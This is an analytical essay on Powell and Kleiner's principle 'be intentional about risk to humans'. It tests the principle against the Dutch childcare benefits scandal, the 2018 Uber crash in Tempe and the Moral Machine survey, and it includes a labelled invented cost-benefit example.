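# "Be Intentional about Risk to Humans": the First Principle of Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner's The AI Dilemma

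## What does "be intentional about risk to humans" mean?

*The AI Dilemma: 7 Principles for Responsible Technology* is a 2023 book by Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner on how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. Powell is a technologist and consultant, and Kleiner is a writer and editor who works mainly on management and strategy. Both teach at New York University and are partners in Kleiner Powell International, a New York consultancy on AI and business. The book grew out of Powell's undergraduate thesis at Columbia University on the self-regulation of AI. Powell and Kleiner began writing it before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and, according to the technology news publisher TechTarget, revised the text afterwards.

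"Be intentional about risk to humans" is the first of the book's seven principles. The other six are to open the closed box (make systems explainable), reclaim data rights for people, confront and question bias, hold stakeholders accountable, favour loosely coupled systems, and embrace creative friction.

### Triple-A systems and the four logics of power

As well as "artificial intelligence", *The AI Dilemma* uses its own term, Triple-A systems, which it defines as "algorithmic, autonomous, and automated" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' review of the book). These systems are also "sociotechnical", meaning they depend on people and social arrangements as much as on technology. In this sense, a Triple-A system includes the company that built the software, the engineers who wrote it and the organisation that runs it. This broad definition matters for a principle about harm, because a program can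 work as its designers intended and still hurt people if an organisation uses it for the wrong task or its staff trust it too much.

The three As are different in Powell (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, a set of slides for a keynote talk that autumn, which lists them as autonomous, adaptive and algorithmic. "Adaptive" there means that a system improves by learning from experience. A scoring formula that never learns would be automated but not adaptive, and a crude formula can do a good deal of damage. The book's version suits the first principle better because it covers such formulas.

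The second piece of vocabulary is the four logics of power, the authors' name for four viewpoints from which people make decisions about AI. The publisher has put the chapter that describes them online as Berrett-Koehler's *Four Logics of Power*. Together with Powell's slides, it gives each logic a different first priority:

- Engineering logic: efficiency, and solving the technical problem that the customer has set.
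- Corporate logic: profit, growth and advantage over competitors.
- Government logic: security, order and service to citizens.
- Social justice logic: people, ahead of profit, efficiency or control.

Powell and Kleiner hold that none of the four is right or wrong in itself and that good decisions need all of them at once, but their chapter also explains how harm gets past three of the four. Casey Cerretani, an AI systems engineer who has led large teams at several big technology companies, told them that an engineer's task is to do what the customer asks. The customer is the company that buys or licenses the system. Concern for the people the system affects is left to others, usually the legal, public relations or customer service department. Warnings then drop out of reports to senior management, because the staff who prepare the reports include what they think their superiors want to hear.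 Cerretani said that companies growing at seventy per cent a year "don't go back and do a lot of housekeeping". Powell and Kleiner explain that "housekeeping" here means any concern for harm to vulnerable groups.

Nobody in this account wants to harm anyone. Each employee does the job as the organisation has defined it, and no one's job includes responsibility for the harm. The word "intentional" is best understood in that context.

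### The wording

In a passage that appears in an article by the trade publication SupplyChainBrain, Powell and Kleiner define being intentional about risk as "continually looking at ways to achieve twin goals". The goals are to deploy a technology so that it realises its potential and to reduce the potential harm to "the people or communities where the technology is deployed". Being intentional about risk also means "not just focusing on it when it's convenient", when reducing it is cheap, or when the subject feels comfortable.

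The definition does not specify who must act. Its reference to deployment suggests the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, whether or not it built the system. The publisher's description of the book mentions the design process, which brings in the builders as well. Powell goes further and wants individual engineers to answer for their work. She told TechTarget that they should have training in responsible practice, "so that if people get harmed, there's actually some form of accountability". Given what Cerretani said about the division of labour, the weakness of spreading duties this way is that the builder and the deployer can each assume that the other does the assessing.

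The wording is clearer about whose risk counts, because it refers to "humans" rather than "users" or "customers". A pedestrian who shares a street with robotaxis has bought nothing and agreed to nothing, but belongs to the community where the technology is deployed. The opening chapter adds that the risk from Triple-A systems is greatest for vulnerable populations, though it may also reach employees and eventually the corporation itself. People far from where a system is used, such as those whose personal data was used to train it, fit the phrase less easily, and the book covers their interests mainly under its third principle, on data rights.

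"Continually" means that assessing a system before launch is not enough, because it can later be used by new people, for new purposes and under new conditions.

Being intentional about risk goes beyond ordinary caution, partly because it removes the excuse of not having noticed a danger. A cautious company deals with the dangers it happens to notice and spends what it can easily spare on safety, whereas Powell and Kleiner expect it to look for dangers even when the answer may be expensive. Kleiner described this to SupplyChainBrain as "building risk avoidance into what we do", because he thinks people are not good at managing risk as it arises. The article contrasts this with repairs on the fly, such as those driverless cars needed when they lost their connection or got stuck in wet cement.

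The definition also requires more than caution. A company that avoided all risk from a diagnostic tool by never releasing it would still fail under the twin goals, because patients whom the tool would have helped would go without it. This makes the principle more favorable to deployment than its title suggests. It also leaves a gap when the two goals conflict, because Powell and Kleiner do not rank them. The duty is to keep looking for ways to achieve both. A company that looks hard for a way to remove a serious danger, finds none and releases the system anyway could plausibly claim to have met that duty. Kleiner's "risk avoidance" sounds stricter than the book's "reducing", but neither phrase sets a level of harm at which deployment must stop.

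### Harm to people, or harm to the business?

Three short statements of the principle are in circulation, and they disagree about why harm to people matters.

A library catalogue's summary of Powell and Kleiner (2023), *The AI dilemma*, tells readers to use cost-benefit analysis so that short-term gains do not put "others" at risk, "or your reputation". Its heading for the principle is "Be Intentional About Risk", without "to humans". The summary lists harm to other people alongside harm to the company's reputation, as though they were the same kind of risk.

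According to the publisher's description of Powell and Kleiner's *The AI Dilemma*, human risk must be "rigorously determined and consciously included in any design process". The description doesn't mention cost or reputation. Harm to people matters here in its own right, so designers must find out how large it is whether or not it would hurt the company. However, "included" leaves open how much weight they should give to what they find.

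Powell's account in an interview, CXOTalk's *Building Ethical AI* (2024), is closer to the catalogue. She presented the principle as part of a "risk-benefit perspective". She said that businesses have always thought about risk, but that the risks and benefits of AI need a separate calculation, which the organisation must then build into its overall analysis. Her clients were keeping the two analyses apart, and she warned that this would cost them a lot of money. The host, Michael Krigsman, suggested that decisions made this way come down to self-serving business risks. Powell did not dispute this, and replied that companies are in business to make money for their shareholders and that doing so is their fiduciary duty.

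The firm's advisory material also treats harm to people mostly as a risk to the business. *AI Advisory*, Kleiner Powell International's page for prospective clients, sets out the "calculus of intentional risk", Powell and Kleiner's method for weighing an AI decision. The page describes harm to people as "reputational damage in the worst-case scenario". Powell's slides have the client ask about reputation, regulation and whether insurance will cover lawsuits. One slide, however, includes the question "What are you NOT willing to do to make money?", which only makes sense if some harms are unacceptable even when they are profitable.

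The difference matters when a system wrongly cuts off payments to people who are poor, isolated and unlikely to find a lawyer or a journalist. The harm is severe, but the danger to the company's reputation may be close to zero. An analyst who follows the publisher's description has to record a serious risk, but one who counts only reputation, fines and lawsuits may record almost none, leaving out the people the opening chapter identifies as most exposed.

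On a charitable reading that reconciles the versions, reputational risk may be a way to put a concern from social justice logic into terms that a board will act on. Powell told CXOTalk that anyone who wants to persuade people has to understand where they are coming from and what will move them. The catalogue summary and the publisher's description are also sales copy, and the catalogue lists the principles in a different order from the finished book, so its wording may reflect an earlier plan. The book's definition, which refers to people and communities and calls for acting even when the costs are high, is more consistent with the view that harm counts for its own sake. But appealing to reputation works only when harm brings bad publicity, and the firm's client material gives no guidance for cases where it does not.

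### Why "responsible technology" and not "ethics"

Powell told CXOTalk that she dislikes the word "ethics" applied to technology because it always makes her ask, "ethics for whom?" Any ethical claim comes from someone's point of view. She prefers "responsible technology," by which she means that everyone is responsible for the technologies they bring into their lives, and responsible to people beyond their own circle. She singled out the billions of people now coming online who don't know that algorithms are at work.

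Her evidence is the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. In the interview, she recalled agreement only that a younger life should come before an older one, and said that respondents in France and Italy rejected even that. Her slides, however, list three points of consensus: save more lives rather than fewer, humans before pets, and children before adults. In either account, the experiment concerns whom to sacrifice and does not show disagreement over whether being hit by a car is a harm. A principle about reducing harm can give some guidance without a shared moral code.

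Calling technology "responsible" instead of "ethical" doesn't fully solve the problem, because when a deployer has to weigh one group's benefit against another's injury, "responsible to whom?" is as awkward a question as "ethics for whom?" The newer label doesn't prevent empty promises either. Powell said in the same interview that when she began her research in 2017, many companies were issuing principles of responsible technology, and much of this looked to her like greenwashing. Her own biography still describes leaders who "bank on ethical AI", so the difference between the terms is probably one of emphasis.

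### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

While Powell and Kleiner were editing the book, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released five principles for automated systems, on 4 October 2022 (their chapter says September). The official announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), called them protections everyone in America should be entitled to. Powell and Kleiner write that the five "map onto principles that we had already identified in our research", and they placed them at the head of five chapters.

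The opening chapter does not match the book's principles to the sections of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, but their content leaves little doubt about which correspond. The Blueprint's sections on algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, and notice and explanation correspond to the principles on bias, data rights and the closed box, and "Safe and Effective Systems" corresponds to the first principle. In the full text, that section calls for consultation with affected communities, testing and risk identification before deployment, monitoring afterwards, and independent evaluation with public results wherever possible. It also covers harms from uses that the designers did not intend but could have foreseen.

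The Blueprint states that the outcomes of these checks should include "the possibility of not deploying the system or removing a system from ...". It is firmer on this point than the book's definition, whose twin goals do not include this option. The Blueprint also addresses the person at risk ("You should be protected"), while Powell and Kleiner address the organisation that creates the risk. This may be why their versions mention reputation and the government's does not.

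The Blueprint never had legal force. It stated that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy" (*White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, 2022). *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025) credits the Blueprint with a profound effect on state and local laws. It also reports that the White House took the Blueprint off its website on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety testing. The text remains in an official archive under a banner that marks it as historical.

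Federal policy has since turned against the state laws as well. Hendrix and Lennett's *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the December 2025 announcement of a national framework to override most state regulation of AI. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the White House's recommendations to Congress of 20 March 2026 favoured "targeted federal preemption" and cautioned against vague standards and open-ended liability, but also prioritised child safety and community protections. An American deployer who adopts the first principle can no longer cite a current White House statement of the same idea.

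### Reception

Reviews of the book are few and favorable. The Kirkus reviewer found the case for combining the four logics convincing and wrote that a reader wanting a single-volume introduction "could do no better". Digital Journal called the book a useful point of understanding and then largely repeated the publisher's copy. Parra Moyano (2024) interviewed Kleiner for the book club of the business school IMD. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff praise the book on its distributor's page, but these are endorsements, not independent reviews. Even the Kirkus reviewer mentions risk only in a list of topics and does not consider whether the first principle would have changed the outcome of any case in the book.

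## Which harms do the authors point to, and would assessment have prevented them?

Four of the many cases Powell and Kleiner draw on in the book and in interviews make a fair test of the first principle. Two are public disasters: a benefits scandal in the Netherlands and a fatal crash in Arizona. The third is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Powell cites in arguing against the word "ethics", and the fourth is an anecdote about a company that preferred not to know what its software could find.

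### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In an interview on the podcast Imaginize World, Kleiner described a Dutch government program that used predictive analytics to identify likely benefit cheats. It singled out people with more than one job, single parents, and immigrants, particularly from Morocco and Turkey. By his account, the state forced 26,000 people to return benefits they could not afford to repay. Many lost their houses, some went bankrupt, and the authorities separated 1,500 children from their parents. He and Powell first heard about the program from a consultant and academic who was affected by it.

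The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so two families with otherwise identical claims could have different chances of being investigated. The officials could not see why a case had scored high.

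The recovery rules, not the high scores themselves, ruined families financially. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as guilty of intent or gross negligence, which made them ineligible for an ordinary payment plan.

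Kleiner's description of the scheme as "AI-based" therefore puts too much of the blame on the software. Many of the best-known cases began when officials investigated childminding agencies for fraud and stopped payments to all the parents who used a suspect agency. The model made some families more likely than others to be investigated, partly because of their nationality. That was discriminatory, but under a proportionate recovery rule, a wrongly flagged family would have faced some paperwork and perhaps a small repayment. Under the actual rule, even a perfectly fair model would have left families ruined, though not the same ones.

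Kleiner's figures are roughly right for their time. Estimates of about 26,000 affected parents were current when the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but by 2024 the authorities had recognised more than 30,000. Statistics Netherlands first counted 1,115 children whom the authorities had removed from affected parents' homes, and raised this to more than 1,600 in 2022. Kleiner implies that the benefit debts caused these separations, but the counts do not show this, because they include children removed for any reason.

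The tax authority had warnings well before the scandal broke. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families whose payments it had stopped. The same year one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards these parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

A conventional review of the model's accuracy and bias should have caught the use of nationality. It could easily have missed the recovery rules, because they were not part of the software. To find the larger danger, an assessor would have had to ask what happens to a wrongly flagged family, including how much it could lose and whether anyone would listen to its objections. The book's definition of a Triple-A system leads to that question because it includes the organisation that runs the software.

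### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

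The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross a road away from a crosswalk.

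With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the system to pause for one second at such moments, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if braking could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it could not. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

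Vasquez was looking down until about a second before impact. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving on public roads she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

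The NTSB's list of contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine closely when it seldom fails. The problem therefore grows as the machine improves. The NTSB also named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

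Uber already knew about most of these dangers. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this, but its software could not anticipate such crossings. Uber also knew that operators used their phones at the wheel. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators doing so, dismissed nine and retrained the rest, but supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos unless someone had reported a problem.

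Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing group, also emailed a specific warning to executives and lawyers on 13 March, five days before the crash. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his complaint that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Fortune (2018) reported that Miller also wrote that the unit needed to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety". The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) says that Miller proposed bringing the second person back.

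Miller's complaint implies about 14 damaged cars in one month. The NTSB found only 37 crashes and incidents in the year and a half before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The NTSB count included only cars in autonomous mode, which may account for some of the difference. But Miller was right about the second operator, whose removal the NTSB also criticised.

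In a deliberate assessment, Uber would have had to ask what would protect a pedestrian if the operator was not looking. In March 2018 the answer was very little. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. It had added the one-second pause to avoid needless braking, and removed the second operator because a new tablet made the work simpler. Each decision had a plausible reason, but together they left one person, doing a job that people are known to do badly, as almost the only safeguard.

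The remedies were also available. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also restored the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its standard braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain, the car also either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly. Of the four cases, this is the one where a competent assessment would most probably have saved a life.

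The authors' statement that an individual "went to jail" over the crash does not match the court's sentence. Vasquez was first charged with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for a criminal case against Uber. Powell wants individuals to answer for harm, but the only individual the courts punished in this case was an operator who had no say over the braking software or the size of the crew.

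### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, not the 233 million responses Powell cited to CXOTalk. She probably confused the number of places with the number of responses. The published results also do not support her recollection that France and Italy put older lives first.

The experiment went online in June 2016 and presented its dilemmas in sessions of 13. In each one, visitors chose whether the self-driving car should stay on course or swerve. The scenarios varied nine factors:

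- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- passengers or pedestrians
- people crossing legally or illegally
- women or men
- fit or less fit people
- higher or lower social status
- staying on course or swerving

The scenarios combined these factors in many different ways, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed people's choices on average. Age had one of the largest effects. Participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

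Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, which fell into three broad groups. The preference for the young was strongest in the "Southern" group, which includes France and Latin America. This is the reverse of what Powell said. The preference was much weaker in the "Eastern" group, which includes Japan and Indonesia, but Awad and colleagues describe no group that favoured the old. They give no separate figure for Italy. Powell's broader point about cultural disagreement has some support, although the researchers are more hopeful than she is. They call the differences substantial but think these "may not be fatal" to an agreed ethics for machines.

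A designer can learn from such a survey what the public is likely to accept. For example, German guidelines from 2017 prohibit any distinction by age when a crash is unavoidable, but Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. The survey's results need some caution because the participants volunteered, and the researchers say the sample may resemble the internet-connected people most likely to adopt driverless cars early.

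The Moral Machine survey contains almost nothing about how likely a crash is or how to prevent one. Its participants knew who was in the road and who would die. In Tempe the software could not distinguish a woman with a bicycle from a vehicle, so a rule about whom to spare would have been useless. The decisions that mattered there, about braking and staffing, came months earlier, and no scenario in the survey resembles them. A risk assessor needs to know how often people cross that road at night, how reliably the sensors identify them, and how fast the car can stop.

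Public preferences can also conflict with the principle. Participants showed a weaker but clear tendency to spare executives over homeless people, and Herzberg had no home address. A designer who followed these preferences would give less protection to the people whom Powell and Kleiner's opening chapter describes as most at risk. Awad and colleagues do not recommend this, and say policymakers need not follow public opinion.

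### The company that did not want to know

The fourth case comes from Kleiner's interview with Imaginize World. Someone in the technology industry had told Powell about work on programs that searched social media. These found predatory behaviour, the targeting of minors and hate speech. When this person asked whether the company wanted to track such material, it said no, because it would then be legally liable. It asked instead for "systems where we don't ever have to hear about it".

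This is weak evidence. Kleiner was repeating what Powell had heard from someone else, and he gave no name or date and did not say what happened to the people at risk. He said that Powell had "lots and lots" of similar examples, but did not describe them. The story is still believable, because the company's motive makes sense. Under United States law, for instance, an online service must report child sexual abuse material that it becomes aware of, but has no general duty to search for it. A company that searches takes on work and legal exposure that it could avoid by not searching.

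This is deliberate ignorance, the opposite of the first principle. The company's own software could detect the danger, so the company did not need an assessment to discover it. It did need to consider who would be hurt if it stopped looking, probably children.

The case is also a problem for the versions of the principle that treat harm to people as a business risk. By the company's own calculation, the risk came from knowing about the harm, so an analyst who followed those versions could have recommended what the company did, at least while the secret held. Kleiner seems aware of this problem, since he said in the same interview that a company's wish to keep a good reputation is "generally not strong enough to withstand the other pressures".

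Both authors mention Salesforce, the business software company, as a more encouraging example because it gives its customers a list of forbidden uses. Speaking from memory, Powell told CXOTalk that she welcomed the restrictions but wondered why they had not been there from the start. Kleiner was more guarded and asked whether Salesforce would really cut off a customer who broke the rules. To do so, the company would first have to be willing to look for violations.

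### Missing assessments and ignored warnings

In both public disasters, the organizations plainly failed to assess some of the risks. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety. The Dutch tax authority built a model to find suspect claims without working out what its own rules would do to a family wrongly suspected. Someone whose job was to look for harm to people could have found both problems before anyone was hurt.

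But in both disasters, and in Kleiner's anecdote, somebody saw the danger and told the organisation. Miller wrote only five days before the crash, which left Uber's executives little time to act, although they had known about the phones for months. Palmen's superiors had years. The unnamed company understood the warning at once and asked not to be given any more. Under the book's definition, the duty is mainly to keep looking for risks. That duty would have produced more warnings like these, but it would not have required anyone to act on them. In the Dutch case and at the unnamed company, ignoring the warnings was a greater failure than not looking for risks.

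## How should an organisation weigh benefits against harm to people?

Once an organisation knows that a system could hurt people, it has to decide whether the benefits justify using it. Powell and Kleiner's method for making that decision is the calculus of intentional risk. Despite the name, it involves no mathematics. Powell described the parts of the method in her interview with CXOTalk, and Powell's slides add some questions for clients, but neither contains a formula, a set of weights or a level of harm at which the answer becomes no. The parts fit together as six steps:

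1. Ask whether the task needs AI at all. Powell's example is a simple tax return, which needs only a "logic tree", a fixed series of questions. She said that many companies skip this step because their boards are pressing them to use AI everywhere.
2. List the full costs, including damage to reputation and to the environment as well as the price of the system. The slides add the cost of not using AI, in lost advantage over competitors.
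3. Bring in the communities the system will affect while it is still in development, because they can see dangers "that only they can imagine".
4. Work out with them the best and worst things that could happen, in the short, medium and long term, and prepare for the whole range.
5. Try the system on a small scale. Powell warned that such experiments often do not scale up, and told companies not to "bet the bank" on AI.
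6. Join the result to the organisation's overall analysis of risk and benefit.

The opening question takes almost no effort to ask and can make the other steps unnecessary. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, saw a "dearth of guidance" for public agencies on whether to use AI in the first place, and CDT (2025) proposed a framework to provide it. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, takes the opposite approach to Powell's boards. He told Harvard Kennedy School's podcast that he begins with the weak points of an existing service and only then asks whether AI is the best remedy.

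Consultation is the step that most clearly serves the people at risk, although the method only lets communities warn the company and gives them no way to refuse. Powell also recommends consultation because it benefits the company. She told CXOTalk that communities' knowledge is intellectual capital the company can turn into money, and that involving people makes them want to hand over their data.

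### A gallon of water per prompt

The result of weighing benefits against harm depends heavily on the figures used. As an example of a hidden harm, Powell told CXOTalk that every prompt to a generative AI tool is like dumping a gallon of water (3,785 millilitres) into the ground. Published figures for the water used per prompt are far lower.

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used data from Google's own servers to estimate that the median text prompt to Gemini, the company's AI assistant, uses 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. A gallon would cover more than 14,000 such prompts. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 45 millilitres for a reply of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words), or 84 replies to the gallon. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates that the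 smallest models use less than 2 millilitres per query and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 uses more than 150, which is still only about one twenty-fifth of Powell's figure.

These numbers differ so widely partly because they cover different things. Google's researchers multiplied the electricity the computers used by 1.15 litres, the water its data centres consume per kilowatt-hour. They left out model training and the water power stations use. Mistral AI included server manufacturing. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes work by Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici, who treat cooling and electricity generation as separate problems for regulators.

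Counting per prompt can also mislead, because one request to an AI agent can set off many calls to a model. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) makes this point. By Mistral AI's figures, a long enough job could use a gallon of water, though Powell was talking about single prompts.

For a company that sends a million prompts a year, Powell's figure implies 3.8 million litres of water, Mistral AI's 45,000 and Google's 260. The largest amount would be a serious objection to the project in a dry region, while the smallest would not fill two bathtubs. Powell is right that companies overlook this water use, but an analyst who used her number could reject a useful system for a bad reason.

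A company can meter its water use, but estimates of harm to people usually have a weaker basis. Murphy and Matthews (2026) write in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that current industry methods rely heavily on subjective judgment.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A benefits office uses software to screen 100,000 families, of whom 1,000 have cheated. The software catches 800 of them. It also wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest families, or 5%. The office recovers €5,000 from each cheat it catches and spends €100 checking each flagged family.

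If C is the number of cheats caught, W the number of families wrongly flagged and H the average harm to each of those families in euros, then:

Total = 5,000 × C − 100 × (C + W) − H × W

The table sets H at €2,000 to cover harms such as missed rent, debt and distress. The right-hand column shows the same screen with a lower error rate.

| | 5% of honest families flagged | 1% of honest families flagged |
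|---|---|---|
| Cheats caught | 800 | 800 |
| Honest families flagged | 4,950 | 990 |
| Money recovered | €4,000,000 | €4,000,000 |
| Cost of checks | €575,000 | €179,000 |
| Gain to the office | €3,425,000 | €3,821,000 |
| Harm to honest families | €9,900,000 | €1,980,000 |
| Total | −€6,475,000 | +€1,841,000 |

With 5% wrongly flagged, an office that counts only its own money calculates a gain of €3.425 million. Counting the harm to honest families turns this into a loss of €6.475 million. Because honest families outnumber cheats by 99 to one, even this modest error rate means that only about one flagged family in seven has cheated.

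The total changes sign when the harm reaches about €692 per wrongly flagged family, so the office only needs to know whether the harm is above or below that amount, not its exact size. The harm is probably below it for a family that spends an afternoon finding its receipts, and almost certainly above it for one that goes three months without payments.

However, the average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The same €9.9 million could mean a loss of €2,000 for every wrongly flagged family, or €100,000 for 99 of them and nothing for the rest. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) makes the same criticism of engineering risk analysis in general, that a single risk value can't distinguish a likely small harm from an unlikely disaster.

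A small trial might not reveal the difference either. If the office tried the software on 1,000 families, the software would wrongly flag about 50. If each of those families had a one in 50 chance of ruin, there would be a 36% chance that none of them would be ruined.

Even the €4 million is open to argument. The money passes from the cheats to the state, so an economist who counted everyone's gains and losses equally would count it as zero, and the 1% screen would then show a loss of about €2.16 million. Most people would refuse to count a cheat's loss of stolen money, and the screen may also deter future fraud. But an organisation has to choose whose losses count before it can do the arithmetic, and here that choice determines whether the screen shows a net gain or a net loss.

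### People who bear the harm and gain nothing

With 1% wrongly flagged, the office's gain outweighs the harm. But the 990 honest families who suffer €1.98 million of that harm get almost nothing from the screen, and no one asked for their consent. The main objection to using cost-benefit analysis for risk to humans is that the harm and the benefit can go to different people in this way. A patient who accepts a painful treatment for better health later gets both. The philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) because it treats a whole society as if it were one person making such a trade.

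Economists have a partial reply. Under the test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. The office passes, since it could pay the 990 families €1.98 million and keep €1.841 million. The test does not require it to pay, though, and the families may reasonably think that being paid is what matters. Even if it did pay, money would not fully make up for a lost home.

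On a rights-based view, some protections should hold regardless of how the benefits and harms add up. An honest family would be entitled to a hearing before the office stopped its payments, and to the same treatment as other families regardless of nationality. Kaminski argues in *The Developing Law of AI* that harms to autonomy, dignity, privacy and equality fit poorly into risk regulation. Nobody can put a value in euros on an insult to a family's dignity, so a calculation would probably count it as zero.

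Protecting rights can also improve the total. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, harsh recovery rules caused much of the financial damage. If a hearing and a limit on repayments cut the average harm in the example from €2,000 to €200, even the screen that wrongly flags 5% would produce a gain of €2.435 million. Someone who believes in rights would want those protections even if they made the total worse.

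But rights cannot replace weighing altogether. Every method of checking for fraud, including checking by hand, bothers some honest people, and a right never to be wrongly flagged would rule out every one of these methods. Someone still has to decide which injuries are serious enough for a right to forbid. Powell's question to clients about what they would refuse to do for money leaves room for such limits, but the slides do not name any.

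### The burden of proof

Nobody at the benefits office knows that the harm is €2,000 per family, so in practice the result may depend on who has to find out. If the families must prove the harm and can't, it is counted as zero and the screen goes ahead. If the office must show that the harm is below €692, it has to investigate before it can start the screen.

Cathy O'Neil, the data scientist who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, objects that the public currently has to prove that algorithms do harm. "I want that burden to be on the companies who profit from using them," she says, in a remark Powell and Kleiner quote in the chapter that Berrett-Koehler put online. They use the quotation to illustrate social justice logic, but do not adopt it as a rule of their own. Under the calculus of intentional risk, companies should consider harm, which is a much lighter duty than proving that a system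 is safe enough.

Troxell and colleagues, engineers at Colorado State University, think even the word "risk" favours industry. They argue that when people call something a risk instead of a danger, anyone who finds it unacceptable has to prove that it is, and the danger can remain while the analysis goes on. The word also implies that people have accepted the danger, when they may never have had the choice. This criticism also applies to Powell and Kleiner's principle, which has "risk" in its name.

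O'Neil's demand also has a drawback, since no company can prove that a system will never hurt anyone. In a collection of views from Harvard Kennedy School, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, argues for weighing benefits against harm. He says that requiring AI to eliminate all risk first would delay its benefits, and that the delay would have its own downsides. He also wants people to compare AI with humans and "not the Almighty", because humans are biased and cause car accidents too.

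The benefits office shows why that comparison matters. Without the software, officials would still choose which families to check. If they went through all 100,000 files and wrongly picked out 6% of the honest families, software that wrongly flagged 5% would spare 990 families. However, officials could probably never get through that many files. If they managed 10,000, they would wrongly pick out about 600 honest families. The software would hurt many more people, despite being more accurate, because it checks everyone.

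Weighing also brings harm into the decision. In the example, the 5% screen proves to be a bad idea once the harm is counted. An office that refused on principle to put a price on suffering, but had no firm rights in place to protect families, could easily leave the suffering out. For an organisation that now counts only its own money, an honest cost-benefit analysis would be a large improvement. O'Neil's demand seems most useful as an addition to that analysis, to settle what happens when nobody knows the figures.

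### Harms nobody has foreseen

An analyst can only weigh a harm that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible disasters from advanced AI into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to measure it. With advanced AI, the list of possible events is incomplete, so there are some harms no one can assign a probability to.

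They illustrate the problem with a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. To use the model, an insurer needs to know how large the losses are likely to be, which requires some idea of what could go wrong.

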